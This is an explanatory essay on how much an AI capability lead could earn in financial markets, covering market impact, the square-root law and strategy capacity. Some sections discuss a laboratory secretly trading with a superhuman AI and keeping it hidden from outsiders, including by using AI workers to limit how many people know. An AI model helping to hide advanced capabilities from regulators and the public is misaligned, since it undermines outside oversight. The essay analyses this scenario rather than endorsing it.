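# How much an AI advantage could earn in financial markets, and how visible the profits would be

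## The claim that an AI lead would be turned into trading profits

In financial markets, people buy and sell claims on future money, such as shares, bonds, currencies and contracts on oil or wheat. Anyone whose estimate of a claim's value is more accurate than its current price can profit by buying when the price is too low or selling when it is too high. Trading firms have long used computers for this, and many now use machine learning. If one actor had an AI lead, meaning AI systems clearly more capable than those of all its rivals, how much could it earn in the markets, and how long would it take anyone to notice?

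Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in a March 2026 social media post that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would be in the financial markets, "almost by definition". He wrote that the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". That "Beats charging for API access", he wrote, meaning charging customers to connect their software to the laboratory's model (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026). A related claim is that traders would be the first outsiders to notice such an AI, because they would be losing money to it.

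*The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay, connected the two subjects before Mollick did. It describes a "super trader" scenario in which advanced AI first develops out of trading systems. Traders try to increase a single number, their wealth, and a machine can be built to do the same.

The post is about fifty words long and leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

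1. Better AI forecasts prices better.
2. Better forecasts yield very large sums of money.
3. Those sums exceed what the developer would earn by selling the AI.
4. The developer can keep the trading hidden.

"Almost by definition" applies to at most part of the first premise. A system that beats people at every mental task would read company accounts better than any analyst. But it still could not predict a fair coin toss, and much of what moves prices tomorrow is news that does not exist today. No definition of intelligence can establish how much of a price movement is predictable or how much money a trader can put behind a correct prediction, because both are facts about markets.

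### How a trade makes money, and who pays

In an example with invented numbers, a share trades at $100. A fund's AI reads the company's filings and its suppliers' shipping records, and estimates that the share is worth $103. The fund buys 10,000 shares for $1 million. Two weeks later the company publishes good results, the price rises to $103, and the fund sells for a profit of $30,000.

The $30,000 came from the people who sold at $100, who would have received $3 more a share if they had waited. The people who bought at $103 got a fair price. One of the sellers needed cash for a house. Economists call someone like this, who trades for reasons unrelated to new information about value, a noise trader. Another seller was an index fund, which had to sell because the company had dropped out of its index. A third had done research and reached the wrong conclusion.

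The index fund matters because it trades under constraints. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) said that markets are only roughly efficient because traders miss or underweight some of the data and because many participants act under constraints that push prices away from fair value. A commentary on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers goes further, attributing a trader's advantage entirely to things that others cannot or will not do because of their mandates, their size or sheer awkwardness. That is one broker's blog and it overstates the case, but constraints do explain why some people keep selling at $100 even when they suspect that the buyer knows more.

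Real forecasts are nowhere near as good as the one above. Suppose that the AI is right 55 times in 100, and that the price moves $3 its way when it is right and $3 against it when it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.55 × $3 − 0.45 × $3 = $0.30 a share, or 0.3% of the price. This is the fund's edge, which traders also call alpha: the return that a trader expects from a forecast beyond what the market pays for bearing risk, before trading costs. On a single trade nobody could see it. The fund expects $3,000 and in fact gains or loses $30,000. Over 1,000 independent trades of the same size it expects $3 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.94 million, and the chance of an overall loss before costs falls below one in a thousand. (Real trades are seldom independent, since a general fall in the market hits many of them at once.)

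Trading costs reduce the profit. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread. If the bid is $99.98 and the ask is $100.02, a fund that buys immediately and later sells immediately loses 4 cents a share to the spread, assuming the spread stays the same. That takes $400 out of the expected $3,000. Much of this money goes to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day and make their money from the spread. Their main risk is trading with someone who has a better estimate of value than the price reflects, known as an informed trader. A market maker who sells a share worth $103 for $100.02 loses $2.98.

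The fund can also profit from bad news. It can sell shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less before returning them. It can also use futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, or options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price. Both give a trader exposure to a large amount of an asset for a small upfront payment. This is one form of leverage, which means exposure to assets worth more than the trader's own capital.

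A hedge fund invests money from institutions and wealthy clients and takes a share of the gains, while a proprietary trading firm, such as Jane Street, trades its own capital. An AI developer that wanted to avoid attention would presumably prefer a proprietary firm, since a hedge fund's clients would see its returns and tell others.

If $1 million earns an expected $3,000 in two weeks, it does not follow that the fund could put in $1 billion, expect $3 million, and repeat this in every market in the world. The order book does not hold $1 billion of shares at $100.02, so the fund's own buying pushes the price up toward $103 before the fund has finished. Traders call the resulting cost market impact, and whether the second premise holds depends on how large it is.

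### Why prices leave a reward for information

An older objection to the first premise is that if markets work properly, there should be nothing left to forecast. It rests on the efficient market hypothesis, set out by the economist Eugene Fama in 1970, which holds that asset prices fully reflect all available information. If so, no investor can systematically beat the market without either superior information or extra risk, according to *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026).

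Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why this cannot be exactly true. If prices already contained all the information that costs money to gather, nobody who paid for research could earn the money back, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then no longer contain that information, because it only gets into prices when somebody finds it and trades on it. Grossman and Stiglitz instead expect a stable amount of mispricing. In Simonian's account of their argument, it is just large enough for informed traders' profits to cover their research costs.

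Suppose mispricings are worth a total of $1 billion a year to the research teams that find them, and a competent team costs $50 million a year. If ten teams split the total equally, each collects $100 million, which attracts more teams. Entry stops at twenty teams, when each collects $50 million and breaks even. If AI then cuts the cost of a team to $5 million for everybody, more teams enter, the mispricings shrink, and again nobody earns more than the cost of the work.

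This does not cap what an AI lead could earn, because the cap depends on competitors being able to enter. Whenever profits exceed costs, somebody else sets up a research team and competes the profits away. But an actor with an AI lead finds mispricings that rivals cannot find however much they spend, so nobody can enter while the lead lasts. Grossman and Stiglitz give a good reason to think that the reward for better information is above zero, but they give no upper limit for information that only one trader can produce. Any limit has to come from somewhere else, such as market impact.

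For the same reason, evidence about AI that everyone can buy says little about an AI lead. Simonian's own subject is the widely available kind, and his conclusion is gloomy. Language models have made it nearly free to generate trading signals, meaning patterns that seem to predict returns, while checking whether a pattern is real remains expensive. An investor who tests 10,000 signals at the usual 5% significance level will find about 500 that pass by pure chance, if none of them is real. Several firms may then trade on the same false pattern and distort prices together. Simonian also proposes a formula for how fast an edge from a text-based signal fades:

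α(t) = α₀ · e^(−λt) · (1 − adoption rate)

Here α₀ is the edge at the start, λ is the speed at which the rest of the market learns the same regularity, and the adoption rate rises as more money follows similar strategies. In his simulation, modest increases in λ or in the speed of adoption cut a strategy's useful life from several years to less than two. He assumes this curve rather than estimating it from trading records, but it is still useful for seeing what a lead would change. If no rival could copy the method, adoption would stay near zero and λ would be small, so the edge would last longer.

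The checking problem is harder to avoid. Twenty years of monthly returns provide only 240 observations, and even a superhuman AI cannot add to the historical record. It might get around this by working out why a price should move instead of searching for patterns, much as a good analyst does. That makes the first premise plausible but not true by definition, and the size of the edge remains very uncertain.

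### Trading against selling

Even a large trading profit supports Mollick's conclusion only if it exceeds what the developer could earn by selling access to its models. He also overstates the choice between the two, because a developer could sell access to last year's model and trade with this year's. But selling its best model to everyone while trading with it would make little sense, since rival traders would buy access and the lead would disappear.

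*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a rough guide to how large the profits would have to be. It considers whether a company could hide a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research. Its main scenario puts the cost of such a project at $10 billion to $100 billion, but this estimate is very loose, since it comes from a naive extrapolation whose full range is $70 million to $2 trillion. The post also explains that companies currently build in public because investors want to see users and revenue, and because a famous product helps with hiring. It presents quantitative finance as a way around the need for publicity, since a company could supply trading firms with restricted models or compete with them directly. This is the best argument for Mollick's view, but it depends on profits in the tens of billions. A trading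 desk that earned $500 million a year would be a good business but would cover only a small part of the cost of a secret project on that scale.

Another reason to doubt the third premise is that trading profits come from other people's mistakes and constraints, which limit how large the profits can be. A company that invents a valuable drug has no such limit, and may earn far more than someone who buys the right drug company's shares. However, Mollick wrote "fast", and drugs take a long time to develop.

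### What an outsider might learn

"Keep it quiet" could mean hiding that someone is trading heavily, who that someone is, that the profits are abnormal, that AI causes them, or how large the AI lead is. Different people could discover different parts of this. Market makers who keep losing to the same kind of order can tell that a well-informed trader is active without knowing who it is. The fund's broker knows who is trading but may see only some of the trades. An auditor sees the profits but cannot tell from the accounts whether they come from AI, luck or an insider's tip.

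Detection means noticing that some trader earns unusual profits, and attribution means establishing who earns them and that superior AI is the cause. The claim that a laboratory would stay hidden and the claim that traders would notice first can both be true if traders detect the profits early but can't attribute them until later.

Hall describes a precedent. As a young trader, he raced to respond by hand to economic data such as the monthly US employment figures. Machines have since taken over that business so completely that, he says, no sensible human believes it possible to profit there systematically. Traders could tell that machines had beaten them, because no person can respond that fast. An AI that wins through better judgement over two weeks leaves no such sign, because its trades look like those of anyone who happened to be right.

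Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that outsiders would be slow to attribute the profits to AI. Traders can infer the information behind a price only if they know how other traders turn information into orders, so the inference fails if an AI's decision rule makes no sense in human terms. His example is a 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo played a move so strange that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. By the time they understood it, the move had helped to win the game. The paper is openly speculative and deliberately looks at extreme scenarios. People can also measure a strategy's profits without understanding the strategy, so his argument explains how the cause of the profits and the size of the AI lead could stay hidden, but not how anyone could hide that the profits are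 abnormal.

Detection alone can reduce the fund's profits, which come from the losses of less sophisticated participants. Brunnermeier expects these participants to withdraw from markets with AI traders or move to venues that exclude such traders. Investors can leave simply because they notice that they keep losing, even if they never learn why.

The secret could also get out in ways unrelated to the markets. The forum post notes that employees talk, foreign intelligence services look for such projects, and data centres are visible from space. An employee could immediately reveal the cause of the profits and the size of the lead, which traders might not work out for years. The post counters that using AI workers would let a company keep the number of informed humans very small, and that the public might dismiss a leak as more AI hype. It rates a secret project as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible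 and concerning", which seems about right given how little evidence there is on either side.

The size of the lead is probably the hardest thing to learn from trading. If market impact limits how much any forecast can earn, funds with a modest lead and funds with an enormous one might report similar profits.

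## How a trader's own orders move prices

Suppose that 10 million of the $100 shares change hands on a normal day, and the fund wants to buy 100,000, or 1% of the day's volume. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most liquid Tokyo stocks, the shares available at the best price typically make up only about 0.01% of a day's volume. Here that would be 1,000 shares. If sellers offered 1,000 shares at $100.02 and another 1,000 at each cent above that, a single order for 100,000 would use up the offers at 100 different prices, the last of them $101.01.

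So the fund buys in pieces. It takes some shares at $100.02, waits for sellers to post new offers, and buys again. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder and the pieces child orders. In Tokyo, a metaorder of up to 1% of the day's volume typically has about ten child orders. Traders wait about 25 seconds between child orders for the smallest metaorders and about 150 seconds for those near 1%, partly to keep market makers from noticing the metaorder.

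Waiting helps the buyer, but the new offers come in at higher prices. Maitrier and colleagues tracked individual sellers and found that after a sale, a seller's next offer is higher on average. The warier sellers raise it by more than 2% of the day's volatility after their first sale, which is over 4 cents for a $100 share with 2% volatility. They may have little stock left, worry that the buyer knows something they don't, or see that demand is strong. The increases get smaller as the sales continue, so the price climbs quickly at first and then more slowly.

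### The square-root law

A simple formula describes the average result:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here I is the market impact, the average percentage by which the price moves against the trader between the start and end of the metaorder. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the total number of shares traded in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility, and Y is a constant near one.

For a stock with 2% volatility and Y = 1, buying 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, from $100 to $100.20. Buying 4% moves it by 2% × √0.04 = 0.4%, to $100.40. With Y = 0.5, a value that several studies report, both price moves halve.

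The fund doesn't pay the full increase on every share, since it buys the first ones before the price has moved much. During the purchase, the increase also grows with the square root of the number of shares bought so far, so the fund pays two thirds of the final increase on average. That is about 13 cents extra per share for the smaller purchase and 27 cents for the larger. The AI that was right 55 times in 100 had an edge of 30 cents a share, so impact already takes most of that edge at 4% of one day's volume.

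The formula implies, surprisingly, that the second half of a metaorder moves the price only about 40% as much as the first half, because √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Mastromatteo, Tóth and Bouchaud (2013), in *Agent based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact*, point out that this cannot hold if a year passes between the two halves, since by then nothing would connect them. Some effect of the first half must therefore persist in the market, and much of the theory is about what that effect could be.

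The other is that speed hardly matters, so a fund cannot avoid its impact by buying more slowly. If a fund takes four times as long to buy the same number of shares, its participation rate, which is its share of all the volume traded while it is active, falls to about a quarter. In the formula, √(Q/V) halves because four times as much volume trades during the purchase, but σ doubles because volatility grows with the square root of time, so the impact stays the same. *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) adds the condition that the participation rate must not be too large.

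### Evidence from Tokyo and from Apple shares

Much of the older evidence came from trading firms' records. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, list fourteen earlier measurements of the exponent, the power of Q to which impact is proportional. The measurements range from 0.4 to 0.7 and cover shares, futures, options and Bitcoin. A firm's records are a biased sample, though, because the firm has its own trading style and chooses when to trade.

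Sato and Kanazawa could avoid this problem because the company that runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange gave them records of every order in every stock from January 2012 to November 2019, with anonymous account identifiers. They treated consecutive market orders (orders that trade immediately at the best available price) as one metaorder if the same trader placed them in the same direction on the same day. They then estimated the exponent separately for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders. A system upgrade in 2015 reshuffled the identifiers, so they counted stocks separately before and after it, for a total of 2,299 cases.

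The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether the difference from 0.5 was real, they simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, keeping the real timing of the orders. The same method gave 0.489 on the simulated prices too, with a standard deviation of 0.062. So the law could be exact, with nearly all of the variation coming from limited data. They also estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, and these estimates averaged 0.493. They varied much more, but by about as much as in the simulation.

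This is very good evidence about the exponent. It also suggests that the square root applies even to traders with unusual strategies. The constant is less settled. It averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders, and Sato and Kanazawa leave open what determines it. They measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a random walk that gap averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so 0.84 in their units would be about 1.3 in the units of the example above. "Near one" is a fair description of the constant, but a fund could easily be wrong about its costs by a factor of two.

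The Tokyo data are also limited to metaorders made up entirely of market orders, while some large funds trade mainly through limit orders, the standing offers in the order book.

Maitrier and colleagues used the same records, for the 100 most liquid stocks from 2012 to 2018, to study the child orders that make up each metaorder. They found that even a single child order moves the price by an amount proportional to the square root of its size, once other traders have had time to respond. This effect then fades in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Adding up the fading effects of many child orders produces the square-root law for the whole metaorder.

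They then tested whether it matters who places the orders. They left every trade in place but shuffled the trader identifiers at random, so an account that had made 5% of the trades still made 5%, though not the same ones. They grouped the trades into metaorders by the same rule as before. No trader had decided to carry out these fictitious metaorders, but their impact followed the same square-root curve as that of the real ones.

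The square-root relationship between order size and price impact can be recovered without real trader identifiers. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, took public trade records, which contain no identifiers, and randomly assigned each trade to one of a few imaginary traders. With about 3 million of the resulting metaorders in Euro Stoxx futures and about 3 million in each of seven Paris stocks, they found the square-root shape and a constant of about 0.5. When they randomly flipped the direction of trades, the impact disappeared, as it should. The match in the constant is weaker evidence than the match in the shape, because in the futures data they could tune the number of imaginary traders to get the right value.

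The Apple study, Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), is much smaller. It uses Nasdaq's anonymous record of Apple orders over 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. Vasaikar divided each day into 30-second intervals and treated each run of intervals clearly dominated by buying, or by selling, as one metaorder, which gave 1,012 metaorders in the first 20 days. With the exponent fixed at one half, he estimated the constant at 0.69. He also gives a corrected value of 0.34, because a run usually contains several people's orders and so overstates the size of any one. When he estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it, he got 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66.

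That rules out impact proportional to size but not much else. The average impacts used in the fit range from 0.026 to 0.056 of daily volatility, which by his formula corresponds to metaorders of roughly 0.14% to 0.66% of the day's volume. He selects periods in which buyers dominated, so it is not very surprising that the price moved in the direction of the trading in 86% of cases. The study is one researcher's work on one stock, so it is useful mainly as a sign that a recent US stock behaves like the Tokyo ones.

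### Information or mechanics

*Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2019) divides explanations of why orders move prices into two schools. In the first, prices move because orders reveal information. People buy when they have reason to think a price will rise, so a sensible seller who sees buying raises the price. In the second, impact is a mechanical effect of supply and demand, and would occur even if no trader had any information.

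Saddier and Marsili (2023), in *A Bayesian theory of market impact*, derive the square-root law of market impact from how market makers learn from trades. In their model, market makers suspect that a metaorder is under way and keep updating their estimate of its direction and speed. The first few purchases change that estimate a lot, but by the fiftieth the market makers are already fairly sure, so each new purchase moves the price less.

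The leading mechanical theory comes from Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), all then at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management. It relies on latent liquidity, the shares that people would trade but have not yet offered in the order book, and does not require traders to know or guess anything. Almost nobody is waiting to sell at exactly the current price, because anyone willing to do so has already sold. More people would sell one cent higher, and twice as many at two cents. If the number of shares people would sell at each price grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, with slope Γ, then the total available up to a distance d is the area of a triangle, ½Γd². A buyer of Q shares must push the price up until ½Γd² = Q, so d = √(2Q/Γ).

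For ordinary metaorders at low participation rates, where most of the evidence comes from, the standard version of the theory predicts that impact depends on the speed of trading, but the data show no such dependence. Maitrier and colleagues propose a fix in which market makers pass the shares among themselves until the price reaches a level at which someone really wants to sell, but they say the idea still needs testing.

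Maitrier and colleagues regard their test, which shuffled trader identifiers to create fictitious metaorders, as major evidence that price impact is mechanical. The test counts against theories in which market makers recognise the start of a particular metaorder, as in Saddier and Marsili's, because a fictitious metaorder has no start to recognise. It is much weaker evidence against information as a cause of impact in general. Market makers who cannot see who is behind an order have to charge every order for the average amount of information, so real and fictitious metaorders would have the same impact even if information were the cause. The fictitious metaorders also consist of real trades, made among other real trades in the same direction. A better test is to send random orders to a real market. Maitrier and colleagues mention that such an experiment took place in 2010 and supports them,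 but nobody has published it.

A fund with a superhuman forecast and a pension fund raising cash move the price equally for the same Q, whether impact is mechanical or reflects the average information in anonymous orders. The dispute therefore hardly needs settling to judge whether an AI lead would be visible. If the price rises by 0.2% while someone buys 1% of the volume, that does not show that the buyer is informed.

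Informed and uninformed purchases can affect the price differently after they end. When an uninformed buyer stops, the price drifts back. The curve that Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud fitted for shares in the bank BNP Paribas implies that about 74% of the impact remains after a period as long as the purchase itself, and about half after nine such periods. If the buyer was right about the company, good news arrives and the price stays up. Seeing this pattern requires knowing which trades belonged to the same buyer and averaging over many purchases, because a stock's ordinary movements over several days are much larger than the impact.

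### Bonart's derivation and the objections to it

Bonart (2026) proposes a third explanation in *Diffusive in plain sight*. It starts from the fact that past price changes hardly predict later ones, because arbitrageurs, traders who profit from predictable price movements, trade on any pattern until it disappears. Physicists call such prices diffusive. Bonart compares the real market with an imaginary one without a particular trader. The real return is x = y + j, where y is the return without the trader and j is the trader's impact. Arbitrageurs would keep both x and y unpredictable, so if the trader's orders are unrelated to y, j must be unpredictable too. Unpredictable steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number, and n child orders move the price by an amount proportional to √n.

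If the trader's orders do anticipate y, impact grows in direct proportion to the trader's participation rate until it is about as large as the price movement the trader foresaw, and follows the square root from there. If Bonart is right, this qualifies the point about visibility, because a trader with very good short-term forecasts would have a straighter impact curve than other traders. But an observer would have to know which orders were the trader's to draw the curve.

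In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (October 2026), Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth call the argument elegant but reject it as an explanation. They first object that it confuses an average with a typical size. Someone who takes 100 random steps typically ends up about ten steps from the start, but their average position is still the starting point. The square-root law describes the average price movement in the trader's direction, and unpredictable prices alone don't imply any such movement. They construct a model market with unpredictable prices in which a single metaorder's impact grows roughly as Q^(3/4) and depends on how fast the trader executes it.

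They argue that getting from there to the square root would require other traders to detect the metaorder, which is very hard. If the metaorder has a 10% participation rate and other people's orders follow little pattern, someone looking only for repeated buying would need about 100 trades to detect it. At a 1% participation rate, with stronger patterns in other people's orders, it would take about a million trades, or 50 trading days in a stock with 20,000 trades a day. They concede that timestamps, order sizes and brokers' habits could make detection easier, but report that they have repeatedly looked for signs of the market reacting to Capital Fund Management's own metaorders and found very little. This may be the most encouraging finding in the dispute for a fund that has an AI lead and wants to stay hidden, although it comes from a firm reporting on itself.

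Bouchaud and colleagues prefer an argument from volume. Suppose 100 metaorders of equal size and random direction make up a day's trading. Under the square-root law with Y = 1, each moves the price by √0.01 = 0.1 times the daily volatility. Their variances add up to 100 × 0.1² = 1, the whole variance of the day. With 10,000 metaorders, the sum is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 again. If impact were proportional to size instead, the sums would be 0.01 and 0.0001, so Y would have to differ enormously between busy and quiet stocks to explain the same share of volatility. Only a square-root law explains the same share with a constant Y. They take this as support for a mechanical cause, but admit they cannot say why metaorders should account for a fixed share of volatility.

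Bonart (2026) answered within a week with *Diffusive Market Impact*, which models many arbitrageurs who each know a little about what the price would have done without the trader, and who each remove a little of the predictability. The square root can then emerge even though none of them could identify the trader. They also have years to do this, because the theory concerns a strategy that runs continuously rather than a single purchase. The weak point is the assumption that the arbitrageurs together know everything about what the price would have done without the trader. Bonart argues that this may be realistic because prices result from what all of them do, but that seems optimistic.

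On one reading, Bonart's theory makes a testable prediction that a metaorder placed weeks after the trader's last one should not follow the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues think their firm's records contradict this prediction, but they are still checking.

### Where the law is untested

All of this evidence comes from purchases that are small relative to the market. Bouchaud and colleagues say researchers typically observe the law for metaorders of up to about 10% of the day's volume. In Tokyo, most metaorders are between 0.1% and 1%, and those near 10% are rare. If a fund bought ten full days' volume of the example stock, the formula with Y = 1 would give a price move of 2% × √10, or about 6.3%, but there is no evidence that so large a purchase would move the price so little.

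Impact might level off for very large metaorders. In the Tokyo data, the few metaorders with more than about 50 child orders raised the price less than the formula implies. Maitrier and colleagues offer two explanations. Traders may attempt such large purchases only when unusually many shares are on offer, in which case a fund that had to buy on an ordinary day would not get the same discount. Or other traders may notice the purchase and come in to sell, in which case the fund pays less but its buying is no longer secret.

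Sato and Kanazawa also excluded days when a stock hit the exchange's daily price limit or triggered a trading halt. This was reasonable because big news usually causes limit hits and halts. But if an enormous order ever exhausted the sellers, it probably happened on one of those days.

The effect of trading for longer is also unknown. The Tokyo metaorders end with the trading day, whereas a fund with an AI lead might buy for months. Bonart estimates that a trader who makes up 2% of a stock's volume for a quarter of a year moves its price by about one day's volatility. He expects his theory to start failing at around that point, as other investors notice that the stock has become too expensive. He also warns that past measurements of impact may become useless when a trader fundamentally changes its style or the amount of money it invests. A fund that went from nothing to a tenth of the volume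 in hundreds of stocks within a year would change both. Its impact could be lower than the formula gives if the high prices attracted new sellers, or much higher if market makers realised what was happening and stopped offering shares.

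## How market impact caps a strategy's profit

With the square-root law, we can calculate how much of a stock a fund should buy on a forecast and how much money the forecast is worth. The stock in the earlier example has a daily volatility of 2%, and $1 billion of its shares trade each day. An AI that predicts the direction of $3 movements in the $100 share correctly a little over 58 times in 100, instead of 55, has an edge of 0.5%.

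With Q and V now in dollars instead of shares, the fund expects to gain the edge, α, on every dollar it buys, and impact takes away Yσ√(Q/V):

profit = αQ − YσQ√(Q/V)

Buying alone would cost two thirds of that, but counting the full price rise as the cost roughly allows for the impact of selling later.

The gain grows in proportion to Q and the cost in proportion to Q^1.5, so profit rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is where the derivative, α − (3/2)Yσ√(Q/V), equals zero:

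Q* = V × (2α/(3Yσ))²

With Y = 1, this is (1/6)² of the volume, or 2.8%. The fund buys $27.8 million, loses 0.33% of it to impact, keeps 0.17%, and expects to earn about $46,000 a day. The general formula for the profit at the peak is

profit = (4/27) × α³V/(Y²σ²)

Q* is the strategy's capacity, the amount of money at which its total profit is greatest. If the fund doubled its purchase to $55.6 million, the expected gain would double to $278,000, but impact would cost $262,000, leaving only $16,000. At $62.5 million, the expected profit would be zero. Many studies use "capacity" to mean this break-even amount, which is 2.25 times Q*, so their figures overstate how much a fund could invest before its total profit starts to fall.

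The $46,000 is a rough figure. If the fund paid two thirds of the final price rise when buying and nothing when selling, it would earn $104,000. If it paid two thirds both times, it would earn $26,000. If Y is off by a factor of two, the profit changes by a factor of four.

### Why impact takes two thirds of the edge

At the most profitable trade size, impact costs two thirds of the edge, whatever the values of Y, σ and V. Trading 1% more raises the expected gain by 1% and the total cost of impact by 1.5%. Profit peaks when those two increases are equal in dollars, which happens when the cost is two thirds of the gain. If impact grew in direct proportion to size, trading 1% more would raise the total cost by 2%, and profit would peak when the cost was half the gain.

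In *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023), Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues get the same two fractions from a more realistic model, in which impact builds up with a trader's recent orders and then fades. When the forecast is about something well in the future, such as an event at the end of the month, the best plan is to hold the impact at two thirds of the edge throughout the day and use up the rest in one last trade. They fitted the model to about 190,000 futures metaorders that Capital Fund Management carried out between 2012 and 2022 and found an exponent of 0.48, which would put the two-thirds figure at 68%. The two-thirds rule is therefore about as reliable as the square-root law.

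Hey and colleagues mainly study what happens when a trader misjudges costs. Suppose the fund believes that Y is 0.5 when it is really 1. It buys four times the best amount and loses about $185,000 a day, even though its forecasts are as good as it thinks. If it believes that Y is 2, it buys a quarter of the best amount and still earns half of the greatest possible profit. Underestimating costs therefore hurts more than overestimating them, and Hey and colleagues find the same asymmetry for mistakes about the exponent. If a trader underestimates the cost of large orders badly enough, a more accurate forecast makes the results worse, because the trader responds by trading more.

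A fund with a new AI lead would be especially likely to make this mistake, because its records would come from smaller trades. It might also be slow to notice. A $111 million position in this stock gains or loses about $2.2 million on an ordinary day, so the accumulated loss would take 144 trading days to equal one standard deviation of the fund's results.

### The cube of the edge

Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight. The fund keeps twice as much on each dollar and can trade four times as many dollars before impact reduces the edge by two thirds. An AI that is right 55 times in 100 has an edge of 0.3% and earns $10,000 a day in the example stock. At 60 times in 100, the edge is 0.6% and the profit is $80,000 a day. The cube relation is the best argument so far for Mollick's second premise, that better forecasts yield very large sums, because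 it means that a gain in accuracy a rival might hardly notice can greatly increase profit.

It also means that a few strong forecasts earn most of the money. If the edge is 0.25% on half of all days and 0.75% on the other half, it still averages 0.5%, but average daily profit rises from $46,000 to $81,000. About 96% of that profit comes from the 0.75% days.

Small fixed costs reduce profit more than they seem to, because profit depends on the cube of the edge left after those costs. Kakushadze (2014) derives this relation in *Factor Models for Alpha Streams*, with costs such as the bid-ask spread included. A spread cost of 0.04% takes only 8% of a 0.5% edge but 22% of the profit. The spread alone would not limit capacity, however, because it takes the same fraction of every dollar traded, and only costs that take a larger fraction as trades grow can limit capacity.

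The cube relation cannot continue forever, because the AI can predict at most the whole of a price movement. Even perfect foresight of tomorrow's price would therefore earn a limited sum in one stock. If the AI knew every movement in the example stock one day ahead and adjusted its trades to the size of each, the formula would give a profit of about $4.7 million a day, roughly a hundred times the original. The AI would have to trade 44% of the daily volume on average, far beyond the sizes at which anyone has tested the square-root law.

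### What raises or lowers capacity

The most direct way to earn more is to trade in more markets. Profit in the formula is proportional to V, and profits in separate stocks add up, so a hundred stocks like this one would earn $4.6 million a day if the AI could forecast each equally well. The total for all markets depends on how well the AI can forecast each one.

A forecast that fades quickly leaves less room for profit. Hey and colleagues estimate that impact fades over about 0.2 days. If the forecast itself fades over one day, the trader following their formula buys faster and loses 80% of the current edge to impact instead of 67%. For a forecast that fades over a month, the adjustment is negligible. Fast forecasts are also riskier to trade, because it is hard to measure how quickly impact fades. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten fits the data almost as well, but a trader with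 a one-day forecast who believed that impact fades over more than about 0.8 days would lose money.

*The Capacity of Trading Strategies* comes to a similar conclusion using the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the yearly standard deviation of its returns. As a strategy grows, its Sharpe ratio falls more slowly if the strategy trades liquid stocks, if its signal fades slowly, and if it performed well before costs.

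Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), in *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, used nearly $1 trillion of trades by one large money manager to estimate break-even sizes for some well-known strategies. In US shares, their estimates were $83 billion for value (buying companies that are cheap relative to their accounts), $52 billion for momentum (buying recent winners) and only $9 billion for short-term reversal (betting that very recent price movements will partly reverse). Novy-Marx and Velikov also find that trading costs do the most damage to high-turnover strategies, which replace their holdings often.

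Adding 18 other developed markets raised Frazzini and colleagues' figure for momentum to $89 billion and for reversal to $13 billion. An earlier study had put momentum's limit at $2 billion to $5 billion. Frazzini and colleagues attribute the gap to their manager's trading costs, which were about a tenth of what others had estimated for an average trader. Such low costs are plausible for a patient, skilled trader. But the paper is a preliminary draft, two of its authors worked at AQR, which invests in several of these strategies, and the third was a consultant there, so the ranking of the strategies is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

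### Combining signals and keeping rivals out

A superhuman AI would presumably have many signals, and their value depends heavily on how much they overlap. Suppose it finds four equally strong signals for the same stock. If they are independent, the typical size of the combined edge is √4 = 2 times that of one signal, so profit is eight times as large. If they are four versions of the same discovery, the other three add nothing to the first.

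Combining signals also reduces how much a fund has to trade. If it would buy 100,000 shares on one signal and sell 60,000 on another, it can buy 40,000 instead. Kakushadze models this for a very large number of signals and finds that the capital a portfolio can absorb is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of the signals' average correlation, so halving the correlation would allow about eight times as much capital. This is a theoretical approximation, and the measured benefits are smaller.

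*What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?* (DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal, 2021) compared trading 18 published signals, such as a company's profitability and asset growth, separately with trading them together. Trading them together cut the cost of impact by about 16%. It raised the break-even investment from $239 billion to $345 billion and the most profitable investment from $116 billion to $165 billion. Yearly profit rose much less, from $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion.

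In their model, a single investor who exploits a signal does best by investing about half of the break-even amount. As more investors use the same signal, each ignores most of the extra cost its trades impose on the others, so together they invest too much. With enough investors, their total profit falls to zero.

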